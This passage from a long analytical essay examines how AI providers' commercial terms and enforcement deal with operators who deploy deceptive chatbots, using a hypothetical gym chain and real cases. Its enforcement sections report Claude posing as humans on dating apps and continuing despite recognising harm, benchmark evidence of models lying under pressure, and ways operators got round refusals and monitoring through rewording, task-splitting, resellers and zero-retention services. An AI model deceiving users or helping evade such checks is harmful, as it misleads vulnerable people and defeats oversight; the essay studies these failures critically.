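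The gym has a slightly stronger argument under OpenAI's documentation warranty. If the documentation said the model follows an operator's instructions, the gym could argue that the service did not match that description. But OpenAI promised only that the services would conform to the documentation "in all material respects", and a model that follows nearly all of its instructions arguably meets that standard. OpenAI also made operators "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs.

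Even a gym that proved a breach would recover little. The $100,000 in lost memberships is lost revenue, which Anthropic's terms exclude by name and OpenAI would call an indirect loss. The refunds are harder to classify, because the gym paid them to outsiders but they followed directly from the wrong answers. If an arbitrator allowed the full $400,000 in refunds, the cap would still limit recovery to $60,000. If the fault had come to light when the gym had been a customer for only three months, the cap would have been $15,000. Under OpenAI's terms, the gym could escape the cap by proving gross negligence. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, so the gym would have to rely on whatever limits the law sets on such contracts.

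Collecting the money also takes time. The gym must try to settle informally for 45 days with Anthropic or 60 with OpenAI before going to arbitration. OpenAI requires whoever starts the arbitration to pay the filing fees. Both companies rule out class actions, so operators with the same faulty model could not sue as a group. However, OpenAI allows batches of up to 50 cases when at least 25 customers with the same or similar lawyers file closely similar claims within 90 days.

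The members might sue OpenAI instead of accepting a refund from the gym. Their claim relates to a customer application, so under the May 2025 wording the gym would have to indemnify OpenAI without limit, even though it had instructed the model not to tell the lie. The gym's own claim against OpenAI for the same lie would be capped at $60,000. Anthropic would have a weaker claim to indemnity from an honest gym. Because no one broke the usage policy, it would have to argue that the members' claim relates to the gym's inputs, and Anthropic's own breaches of the law would reduce whatever the gym owed.

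### When a publisher sues the gym

If the dishonest gym's chatbot also gave members a training plan that reproduced several pages of a published book, the publisher might sue the gym for $200,000. IP cover exists for claims like this, but the provider may refuse to pay because the same chatbot was lying to members about cancelling.

Anthropic's indemnity covers only use that complies with its terms. On a strict reading, all use of a chatbot with a deceptive system prompt is unauthorised, so the gym has no cover for anything the chatbot produces. On a narrower reading, only the use that led to the claim matters, and asking for a training plan does not breach the usage policy.

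The gym could support the narrower reading with section K.3, under which a breach removes cover only to the extent that the allegation arises from that breach. If any breach ended all cover, that limit would have no purpose for operators. Anthropic could answer that K.3 applies to both parties and still has a purpose when the breach is Anthropic's. The narrower reading is fairer, because the lie about cancelling did the publisher no harm. But the strict reading is a natural reading of the definition in K.1, and a deceptive operator could not count on having its legal costs paid while the two sides argued over which reading applied.

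The same gym would be safer with OpenAI. In November 2023, OpenAI's IP indemnity excluded claims arising from the operator's "failure to comply with this Agreement" or with the law. The May 2025 copy omits that exclusion. The service terms still withhold the indemnity from operators that ignored "any relevant citation, filtering or safety features or restrictions", and OpenAI could argue that its usage policies are such restrictions. The word "relevant" weakens that argument, because a ban on deceiving people does nothing to prevent copying.

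An operator could lose its indemnity for several other reasons. The table compares Anthropic's current exclusions with those in OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026 and its May 2025 agreement.

| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knew, or should have known, that the output infringed | No cover | No cover |
| The operator changed the output | No cover | No cover |
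| The operator combined the output with other companies' technology | No cover | No cover |
| The claim arises from material that the operator fed to the model | No cover | No cover for output if the operator had no right to use the material |
| The operator used the output as a brand name or logo, and the claim is about trademarks | No cover | No cover |
| Someone used a patented invention that the output described | No cover | No specific exclusion |
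| The operator switched off or ignored filters or citations | No specific exclusion | No cover |
| The operator's breach of the contract gave rise to the claim | No cover | No general exclusion in the May 2025 copy |

The exclusion for combined technology could cause the most trouble in practice, because almost every chatbot combines a model's output with other software. Anthropic's exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination, so displaying a copied training plan on the gym's website should not remove the indemnity. OpenAI's exclusion for output "used in combination with products or services" from outside OpenAI has no such limit, although the indemnity would cover almost nothing if the exclusion applied to every website.

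If the indemnity doesn't apply, the gym has to pay the publisher itself. It has little chance of recovering the money another way. Under OpenAI's contract, the indemnities are a party's "only remedy" when the other side violates a third party's IP rights. ConductAtlas (2026) records that the clause is still in the January 2026 agreement, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has a similar one. Anthropic's indemnities are the sole remedy only for claims they cover, so a gym without cover could in theory still sue Anthropic for breach of contract. But Anthropic disclaims any warranty against infringement, and the liability cap would limit anything the gym recovered.

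The result may also depend on whom the publisher sues. If it sues the gym, OpenAI's output indemnity applies. If it sues OpenAI for producing the copied pages, OpenAI could treat this as a claim related to customer content and demand that the gym pay. The gym would reply that the service terms prevail and require OpenAI to pay for infringing output. OpenAI could answer that those terms cover the gym's use and distribution of the output, not OpenAI's own copying. Anthropic's terms create less of a problem because the operator's indemnity does not mention outputs, and copyright infringement by Anthropic would count as its own violation of law.

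If OpenAI expects to face an infringement claim, it may also buy the rights it needs or change the service. If neither is commercially practicable, it may end the agreement and refund unused prepayments. The gym would then avoid further claims but would have to find another model.

### What end users can still claim

These clauses do not reduce what a gym member can legally claim, because she is not a party to them. If consumer law entitles her to $80 from the gym, the gym owes her $80 no matter how little it can recover from its provider. The cap also would not limit any claim the law gave her against the provider.

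The arbitration clauses do not bind her either. The operator gives up the right to join a class action against its provider, but members who have not accepted any terms from the provider keep any legal right they have to sue it as a group. The gym's own membership agreement may include an arbitration clause or a limit on liability. How far such a clause is enforceable depends on consumer law, not on the provider's commercial terms.

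Anthropic's required notice that users should check factual statements could still hurt her case. It does not bind her as a contract term, but a defendant could cite it to argue that she was careless to believe the chatbot. That argument is much weaker for a question about the gym's own cancellation procedure than for a date in a history quiz, because checking the answer would have meant asking the gym again.

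The indemnity gives the provider a claim against the gym, but it does not release the provider from anything it owes a deceived member. The provider's claim is worth only as much as the gym can pay, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not require operators to carry insurance. If the gym went bankrupt before the judgment, a member with a valid claim against the provider could still collect her $80 from the provider, which would then have to seek repayment alongside the gym's other creditors.

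## Four views of what these terms achieve

The gym chain profits from its false answer about cancelling until someone makes it stop or pay. People who write and study providers' terms disagree about how much the terms help to do either. Providers present them as a restraint on deception, while critics see them mainly as protection for the provider. Another view is that they push deceptive operators towards suppliers with looser terms, and some legal scholars would rather leave enforcement to public law.

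### Providers as gatekeepers

The best case for the terms draws on older work on corporate fraud. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that was mainly someone else's but that they might have prevented. His gatekeepers are private parties, such as a company's accountants and lawyers, who can disrupt wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it. A company that wants to publish false accounts usually needs an auditor to sign them, and an auditor who refuses can stop the fraud before investors lose money.

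A model provider seems well placed to do the same. The gym's lie takes one sentence in a system prompt, but it reaches members only while a model delivers it. The provider can withdraw the model without waiting for anyone to sue, which matters most when each victim has lost only a little. A large provider also supplies many operators, so one competent team could in principle monitor all their chatbots.

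Withholding a service works only if the wrongdoer cannot easily replace it. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues pointed out in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) that OpenAI's GPT-3 reportedly cost more than $10 million to train, so very few organisations could build their own. A gym chain still can't train a substitute, but it may be able to rent or download one.

Providers describe their own role in similar terms. Anthropic says its usage policy is meant to keep its products from contributing to "real-world harm". It has a team that monitors for violations and forbids banned customers from returning through a new account or someone else's. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", a phrase broad enough to include the gym's members.

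Contractor and colleagues made a more general case for written restrictions, proposing that developers who share code and models attach licences forbidding particular uses. Technology companies and policy institutes had already published dozens of ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce, and legislation was slow. A licence is a contract, so the developer can take legal action over a breach. Contractor and colleagues admitted that this burdens the developer, who has to find violations and be prepared to litigate or arbitrate.

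*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. It argues for more standard wording, so that the clauses don't confuse users or lose their effect. The number of adoptions shows that the idea was popular with developers, but not that the licences changed how anyone who downloaded a model behaved.

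These licences are weaker than a provider's terms because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many AI terms, but they accept that a company can close an account if it keeps its model on its own servers.

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, is also mostly critical, but thinks that usage policies, while unlikely to change what the average individual does, are more likely to limit corporate users, who are wary of legal risk. That seems right for a bank with a compliance department, but it is less reassuring about a company whose whole business is trapping people in subscriptions.

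Kraakman's account fits model providers only in part, because he was writing about liability, which gives an auditor a reason to turn away a paying client. The provider's terms let it refuse an operator but impose no penalty on it for ignoring violations. If a court did hold the provider liable, the operator's indemnity is meant to shift the cost back to the operator. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article on private firms as public enforcers, describes companies that reserve the right to inspect third parties and must "pressure or punish the wrongdoer" when they find violations. Those firms have something like a public duty, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have promised end users nothing of the kind. The article also warns that badly designed private enforcement creates "unaccountable authority".

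More than one gatekeeper may stand between an operator and its end users. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article about securities fraud, describes the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a deal as "an interlocking web of protection". A gym that buys its model through a cloud platform similarly depends on two companies, the platform and the model's developer. But in 2024 Klyman found little evidence that companies hosting other developers' models were enforcing those developers' policies. Doing so would have been hard because the policies differed. Amazon's cloud service, for example, sold models from at least seven developers, and Anthropic's list of prohibitions matched each of the other six developers' lists on fewer than 60% of the categories Klyman compared.

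### Terms that protect the provider

Klyman's study is also the fullest source for the view that usage policies mainly serve the companies that write them. Klyman went line by line through 30 developers' policies as they stood in April 2024 and recorded 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's had 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Anthropic and OpenAI have since rewritten their policies, so the counts are out of date, but Klyman's argument about motives doesn't depend on them.

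More policies explicitly prohibited misinformation than any other subject: 26 did, compared with 21 for material harmful to children. Klyman inferred that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of the harm. That inference is weak because all 30 policies also banned unlawful content, so a developer may have seen no need to list child abuse material separately. Misinformation is often legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to prohibit it explicitly.

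Klyman has stronger evidence about enforcement. Developers wrote the rules without input from users, decided alone what the rules meant and rarely reported what they did about breaches. Of 14 developers in an earlier transparency study that Klyman cites, eight disclosed whether users could appeal and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons for their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suspected that some policies were a form of public relations, because publishing a policy costs a company almost nothing if it does not invest in enforcement.

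This discretion suits a provider well. The gym chain pays it $60,000 a year, and the members who would benefit from a suspension pay it nothing. The provider can leave the chain alone as long as nobody notices the deception, and if the chatbot causes a scandal, it can point to its ban on deception and suspend the chain the same afternoon.

The other half of the criticism is Klyman's argument that developers use these policies to shift responsibility onto users. Klyman's example is the licence for Meta's Llama models, which requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model, although many users are poorly placed to prevent the harm.

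Later studies found the same pattern in terms for ordinary users. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 tools, all of which had online terms. Virtually all the terms required users to indemnify the provider, and a substantial majority limited users' claims and remedies, for example by excluding negligence claims and capping damages. Newman and Sawicki call users "copyright crumple zones" because they absorb the impact of disputes between AI companies and copyright owners. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which published the study, wrote in *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* that one-sided terms can act as "liability shields". However, mandatory arbitration was less common than in an earlier survey of online terms in other industries, appearing in 51% of the terms compared with 66%.

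Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the November 2025 consumer terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None promised accuracy, and all made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, at the risk of losing their accounts, even though users have no control over how the model works. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) documents similar terms for AI coding tools. GitHub's terms, for instance, require users to ensure that the code Copilot suggests breaks no law and infringes nobody's rights.

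These critics were mostly looking at people who use a chatbot or coding tool themselves, and their complaints apply unevenly to operators. Operators get IP cover, which Newman and Sawicki found ordinary users do not. They also write the system prompt, so the dishonest gym can't object that it is being held responsible for something outside its control, because it told the model to lie. The criticism is much stronger for the honest gym whose model disobeyed its instructions and gave members the wrong answer, since that gym may have to indemnify OpenAI without limit and can recover very little in return.

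### Deception that moves to another supplier

On the displacement view, strict terms burden honest operators while deceptive ones move to other suppliers. No one appears to have defended this view in full, so it is best treated as an argument. An honest hotel, for example, reads the usage policy, puts an AI notice on its chatbot and accepts an indemnity it will probably never have to pay. The dishonest gym switches to a permissive vendor that never checks, or downloads an open-weight model, and gives its members the same false answer about cancelling. The strict provider has fewer dishonest customers, but the gym's members still can't cancel. They may even be worse off, because the gym's new supplier will never look at its system prompt.

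Henderson and Lemley come close to this when they write that terms may discourage good-faith research "while not impeding bad actors", but they were discussing researchers who test open-weight models and did not claim that anyone changes supplier. A bad actor whom the terms do not impede has no reason to leave. A strict provider's terms can displace an operator only if they cause it real trouble or it expects them to. Someone who thinks the terms are never enforced therefore cannot also blame them for driving the same operators away.

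Klyman mentions that developers that want as many business customers as possible may avoid use restrictions, because those customers' cautious lawyers could recommend a model without any. Operators who leave a strict provider for this reason are law-abiding ones worried about breaching a long policy by accident, so the provider could lose customers without any deception moving to a competitor.

Policies differed widely in 2024, but choosing the supplier with the shortest list of banned uses would not have helped the gym much. Even the shortest lists banned unlawful content, and most of the 30 policies also forbade passing off machine-generated content without adequate disclosure. The gym would need a supplier that doesn't enforce its rules, or a model that has none. Klyman found several models with no restrictions on use, including Mixtral-8x7B from the French developer Mistral and xAI's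 Grok-1, both of which anyone could download under a standard open-source licence.

### Leaving the job to public law

One can argue that providers' terms add little because they mostly forbid what the law already forbids. A gym whose chatbot lies to members about cancelling is liable under consumer law, and owes them the same amount, whether the chatbot runs on Claude, an open-weight model or a simple script. The argument is stronger for lies about what customers are entitled to than for conduct the law doesn't cover, such as a chatbot never mentioning that it is an AI in a country that doesn't require it to.

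Henderson and Lemley go further and would prefer "statutory provisions, not private fiat" to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. This is partly because they think that model weights and outputs are largely uncopyrightable, which leaves little for a licence to cover, and that copyright law may also override some contract claims. These points weaken the case against the gym less, because it accepted a contract for a hosted service and broke a rule unrelated to copying. Henderson and Lemley also see strong reasons to enforce terms against using outputs to deceive people.

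Their political argument applies to the gym more directly. Lawmakers are subject to public oversight, whereas an AI company writes its terms alone and enforces the ones it cares about. Henderson and Lemley expected companies to enforce their bans on building competing models long before their rules on responsible use. When they wrote in 2024, no developer had sued to enforce either, although some had closed accounts. People had used open image models to make fake intimate pictures, which the terms of nearly all such models prohibited, but San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued the websites responsible.

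Henderson and Lemley also see an advantage in private rules, because a company can forbid by contract some hate speech and disinformation that the First Amendment may prevent American lawmakers from banning. That constitutional protection doesn't help the gym, since consumer-protection law can apply to a business that lies to customers to keep them paying.

*Beware of the Watchdog*, a paper on the ethics of gatekeeper liability, questions whether the law should target intermediaries when it could pursue the primary wrongdoers, and argues that targeting intermediaries may be unfair and have bad consequences. The law can reach the gym chain directly, because it has premises, a bank account and a public name. A company that runs a fake dating app from an unknown address is much harder to find, and its model provider may be the only business the law can reach.

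Public law also needs someone to enforce it. Newman and Sawicki point out that many American laws depend heavily on private lawsuits. In a typical year, private plaintiffs file hundreds of antitrust cases, while the federal agencies bring a few dozen at most. The gym's members are unlikely to sue. A public authority could act for all of them, but it would first have to hear about the chatbot and then choose to pursue it over other cases.

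### Which views are compatible

Most people who defend contract terms also want public law. OpenAI calls its rules "no substitute for legal requirements", and Contractor and colleagues offered their licences as "a complement to governmental legislation". Kraakman treated gatekeeper liability as a supplement to penalties on wrongdoers. Defenders of contract terms disagree mainly with those who would rely on statutes instead.

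A statute can also require providers to impose certain contract terms. Under California's AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, a provider that licenses a generative AI system must oblige the licensee by contract to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The rule does not stop a chatbot from lying about gym memberships, but it removes the provider's discretion over whether to impose and enforce the term. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the rule will achieve much for open-weight models, because they do not think the licence terms are enforceable.

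Terms that protect the provider can also restrain deception. A provider that fears bad publicity may cut off the gym within hours, and the gym's members benefit whatever the provider's motive. The two purposes conflict when a deceptive operator is a valuable customer and the deception is unlikely to become public, because a provider concerned only with itself would then do nothing.

Critics of one-sided terms tend to ask for legislation. Newman and Sawicki want lawmakers or regulators to void some of these terms. They also want companies penalised in some circumstances for using them, because an unenforceable clause can still frighten people out of suing. Pandit and colleagues call on European authorities to strengthen consumer protection. Neither proposal would directly change a contract between a provider and a gym chain, since both concern the terms that individual users accept.

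Displacement also matters less where public law is strong. The gym gains little by switching to a permissive vendor if a regulator is likely to catch it, because it would still be liable to its members. But when no regulator is watching, the strict provider may have been the only obstacle to the deception, and removing the gym from its service would leave the members with no protection in practice.

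### The questions on which they part

The gatekeeper argument fails if providers cannot detect or stop deceptive deployments. A false instruction about cancelling looks much like a true one to someone who does not know the gym's rules, and on some cloud platforms the provider may not see the conversation at all. Klyman's criticism of discretionary enforcement adds another doubt, because a provider might see the deception and ignore it.

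Even if providers miss most deception, the threat of having to pay could deter operators. Defenders can point out that an indemnity might cost the gym several times its yearly bill. But the indemnity matters only if someone sues the provider, and an operator that thinks this unlikely may ignore it. People who trust public law more would expect fines and refunds to have more effect than anything in the provider's contract.

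Both the gatekeeper argument and the displacement argument depend on how much an operator loses by leaving its provider. The threat of suspension is serious if changing models would take months of work or make the chatbot noticeably worse, but not if the gym can easily switch to another provider over a weekend.

Operators may stay with a provider even if leaving is easy. Supporting the displacement argument requires evidence that deceptive operators leave because of the rules and keep deceiving people afterwards. Businesses also change models to save money or get better answers, so counting how many switch would not be enough.

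## Can providers detect and stop deceptive deployments?

Anthropic and OpenAI catch some deceptive operators. In 2026, each reported cutting off a business whose chatbots posed as people. The chatbots in Anthropic's case talked to at least 25,000 end users in two weeks. But the published cases involve fraud and political manipulation, and many of the people behind them left traces that an ordinary business, such as a gym chain with a real address and its own bank card, would not leave.

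### From a flagged message to a ban

Enforcement usually begins with software. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular kinds of text, on what goes into and out of its models. Some of them block an answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic does not treat a block as proof of a violation, because a student may ask about the same toxin as a poisoner. The blocks it has described cover subjects such as biology, cyberattacks and explosives, where a single answer can do far more harm than a false statement about gym memberships.

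Other monitoring is slower and covers the whole account. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a business that connects its software to the models gets a warning when violations across its account pass certain thresholds. Anthropic does not say how high the thresholds are, or whether they are based on the number of violations or their share of traffic. If they are based on share, an operator could hide one dishonest chatbot behind a large volume of harmless work, such as summarising invoices.

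Human investigators take over in serious cases. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes an example from May. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Staff reviewed the request, noticed that a military institute would host the work, and looked further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

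Outsiders start some investigations. A research project called All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to another operation in Kenya. End users are the natural people to report a deceptive chatbot. Anthropic has an email address for reports of harmful output, but a gym member would first have to find out that the gym's chatbot runs on Claude, and the gym doesn't have to disclose that.

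Under its usage policy, Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation by warning the operator or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating its access. An earlier version archived by ConductAtlas set a stricter condition: "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". Anthropic can now act on suspicion, although its commercial terms still require a reasonable belief before it suspends a business. The policy's list of measures does not include asking the operator for an explanation, so an operator may not get to explain itself until it appeals.

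That can be hard on an honest company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the firm Belo lost access for 60 employees one Friday. Anthropic's email cited the usage policy without naming a rule and offered only an online form for contact. Nothing in the article suggests that Belo deceived anyone. Still, the episode shows that Anthropic is willing to cut off a paying business at once, which is what the gym's members would need.

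Appeals go to the same team that enforces the policy. A banned user has to log in to reach the appeal form, and members of a suspended organisation can request a review from the screen that shows the suspension notice. Anthropic has warned of slow replies after a recent launch. A chatbot that Anthropic suspended by mistake would presumably stay offline during the wait.

### What the provider cannot see

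A provider that serves an operator directly can process the system prompt, the end user's messages and the model's replies, but it does not receive the web page around them. The traffic would look the same whether the gym's chat window clearly labelled the assistant as an AI or showed a photograph of a receptionist.

Anthropic's disclosure rule is hard to police because it lets operators put the AI notice in the product's interface instead of the conversation. A conversation without a notice therefore doesn't show that the operator broke the rule. To check, someone at Anthropic would have to open the product. That takes a minute for one chatbot, but nobody could do it regularly for every operator.

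Providers have an even harder time telling whether a statement is true. Two gym chains might both instruct their chatbots to say that members can cancel only by letter, which is the real rule at one chain and a lie at the other. If the prompts and answers are identical, a classifier that sees only the text cannot distinguish the honest deployment from the deceptive one. A human reviewer would need the membership agreement and perhaps some knowledge of local consumer law.

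Even if dishonest prompts tended to look slightly different from honest ones, most of the businesses flagged would be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider hosts 20,000 chatbots that answer questions about cancelling, and 100 give dishonest answers. A classifier that flagged 80% of the dishonest chatbots and 5% of the rest would flag 80 dishonest chatbots and 995 honest ones, so about 93% of its flags would be mistakes. The same problem arises with any misconduct that is rare and looks like normal business. A provider that suspended everyone flagged would lose many good customers, and one that investigated each case would need a large staff who understood details such as the terms of gym contracts.

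Some operators reveal deception in their instructions. If a hotel tells a model to "always say that only two rooms are left", the instruction itself is suspicious. But the hotel could avoid writing it by having its booking software always report two rooms left, whatever the true number. The model would repeat that figure with no sign that it was false, and neither the model nor the provider could find the deception because it would take place entirely in the hotel's own systems.

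Providers also cannot review traffic under zero-data-retention arrangements, because they do not keep the model's inputs and outputs. Businesses have good reasons to want this, such as protecting patients' records, but it leaves investigators little to examine. The platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the platform's operator regained access within days, and its customers meanwhile continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data. As discussed earlier, Anthropic also has no access to most conversations that run through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex.

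Resellers hide from the provider who is using its model. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A provider can learn little about any one of these customers from a warning threshold set for the whole account.

Deceptive chatbots are still easier to catch than some other forms of deception. Anthropic notes that it can't see an influence operation once it goes live, because the fake articles are then on other companies' websites. A chatbot uses the model for every reply, so the provider has a new chance to notice the deception each time.

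### Dating apps that ran on Claude

The clearest example of a large deceptive deployment is a network of more than 20 dating apps that a studio in China built for users in the United States and advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented characters on the apps, all run by Claude, talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person.

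Users swiped through a feed in which about three profiles in four were Claude and the rest were real people. The studio paid these people for each message, video call and social media follow. Claude could not do some of these things, and a live video call with a real person would help convince a sceptical user that the app was genuine. When the real people wrote messages, another company's model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. Users paid for more messages and matches with coins they bought in the app.

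The studio's system prompt told Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Software also faked likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Anthropic reports that the prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that neither the fraud nor the charging was visible in any single exchange. Many legitimate companion apps also tell the model to stay in character. This studio, however, had told users in its advertising, outside the conversation, that they were meeting humans.

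The studio also deceived the app stores. Its developers wrote a component that changed the apps' interface only while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and they varied the code across more than 20 versions so that the stores would not link the versions to each other. An operator may thus get past several companies' checks if each company sees only its own part of the product.

Anthropic banned the accounts, including many throwaway organisations and accounts belonging to the studio's employees, and told other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It does not say how it first noticed the apps, how long they had been running before April, or how much their users had spent. It does say that most of the accounts were linked to Chinese proxy networks, which disguise where traffic comes from, and that its general systems for detecting account abuse often catch such accounts. An American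 studio paying with its own card would not have stood out in the same way.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a smaller case of the same type. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer over a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis. The people behind it, very probably in Cambodia, advertised to young Indonesian men on social media. A man who followed the link reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what sort of woman he was looking for and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human scammers with help from ChatGPT pressed him to pay for a series of "missions".

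OpenAI thinks the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' own messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. They were careless about what they told ChatGPT. They had it write daily reports on each victim, with an estimate of how much more money they could extract, and at least one worker gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A gym chain's managers are unlikely to reveal a deceptive chatbot's purpose to its provider so openly.

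In another case from the same report, scammers used ChatGPT to invent at least six law firms that offered to recover money for people who had already been defrauded. The scammers worked manually through ordinary accounts, so they were not operators in the sense used here.

### Companies that sold fake supporters

Two of Anthropic's cases involve established companies that used Claude to deceive the public for paying clients. The first is LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites with invented journalists to the agency, along with a matching X account for each site and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different readers.

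Few real people seem to have noticed the operation. Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before it could build an audience. But the sites had been online since the middle of 2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the sites were up for months before Anthropic acted.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, each with a settling-in period to make it look real, and let its user set how many artificial views a politician's posts would get. One request was for a million views for the prime minister. The company also tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Anthropic detected the account through its own systems and removed it.

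OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote posts for covert social media campaigns. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI believes the people behind it probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI banned both groups and found almost no sign that real people had engaged with the posts.

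These companies misled people through posts on other companies' platforms, not through products built on Claude or ChatGPT. The cases still show that providers will ban a registered business as well as a criminal gang. They also show that the work can closely resemble normal marketing. In the Kenyan operation, one person produced batches of 50 political posts that looked like the views of ordinary citizens, and used the same template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

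### No published case of an ordinary business

None of these reports describes a provider cutting off a normal business because its chatbot misled customers about prices, contracts or services, so the gym chain would be the first such case. This may partly reflect what providers choose to publish. Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones, so it could have suspended dishonest retailers without mentioning them. But a provider that wanted operators to take its ban on deception seriously would have a good reason to publicise such a case.

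The closest case involves another AI developer. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. Over one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the requests contained sensitive information that the customers did not know they were sharing with another company.

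This was a real business misleading its own customers on a large scale about what they were buying. But Anthropic presents the case mainly as theft of its technology, because Moonshot saved some of the exchanges and used them to train its models, which is also how Anthropic itself was harmed. The report also describes the reverse, in which fraudulent resellers offered cheap access to Claude and secretly supplied a different model.

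In January 2024, *The Washington Post* reported, OpenAI suspended the developer Delphi over Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A political action committee supporting Phillips had commissioned it. OpenAI's rules at the time banned political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. The suspension, which is sometimes cited as a precedent, shows that public attention can bring a quick response. But voters who used the bot saw a notice that it was an AI, so the case is little evidence of how OpenAI would treat an operator that lied to its customers.

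### When the model itself refuses

A provider can also train its models to refuse deceptive instructions. This could work even on a cloud platform where nobody at the provider can read the conversation, because the model still processes the operator's prompt.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and is used in its training. Claude should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer and follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. But operators cannot override some protections for users. Claude should never deceive users into thinking they are talking with a human or manipulate them against their interests, for instance with false urgency. It should also refuse to help an operator break consumer-protection law at users' expense. If an operator has forbidden a subject,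 Claude should at least tell users that it cannot help with it, so that they can look elsewhere.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks operators' instructions above those of end users. In the 2025 editions, honesty towards the user was a default that operators could change within the limits of OpenAI's policies. Preventing deception therefore depended more on the usage policies and the people who enforce them.

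Models can behave quite differently from how their companies want. Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). They first asked a model neutral questions to establish what it took to be true, then gave it a role or an instruction that pressured it to say something else. In one test, the model played a public relations assistant for the Fyre Festival, a failed music festival, and had to answer a question about whether the organisers had cheated their customers. This set-up is very close to that of a business chatbot whose operator has something to hide. None of the 30 models tested was honest in more than 46% of cases. The other cases included evasions as well as lies, and newer models may do better.

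The dating apps provide more recent evidence from actual use. Anthropic sampled the exchanges and found that Claude stayed in character in effectively all of them. In a few, Claude's reasoning identified the harm but it continued anyway, including with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic does not report how many users sincerely asked whether they were talking to a person, which is where the constitution's rule is clearest. But with thousands of lonely people exchanging dozens of messages each, it would be odd if few had asked.

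Claude refuses some requests, most often when the bad purpose is obvious. In the Malaysian case, it identified one document as material for political defamation and objected to language that evoked a psychological operation. The company then negotiated milder wording and continued to build the same thing. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group writing malware, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the group broke the work into small pieces. The manager of the Russian radio operation had Claude score staff on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out what the criteria measured, the manager relabelled them in neutral terms and kept the scores.

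An operator sees each such refusal immediately, so it can learn from it and try again. The gym chain would hardly need to experiment. A well-trained model should refuse if the chain writes "We're cheating our members, so tell them they have to write a letter" in its system prompt, but "Members cancel by letter" is a plausible rule from a business that ought to know its own rules. The model's training might cover the laws that entitle consumers in some places to cancel online, but the model would often have no information about where the member lived or how she had joined. Refusing every such instruction would also make the model useless to an honest gym that does require a letter.

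The model's refusals therefore miss much of the same deception as the provider's monitoring, since both work best against deception that someone has written down. Refusals do add some protection when the lie is about the model itself, such as a claim to be a woman living in Leeds, because Claude can detect that lie without checking any outside facts.

### What the ban counts show

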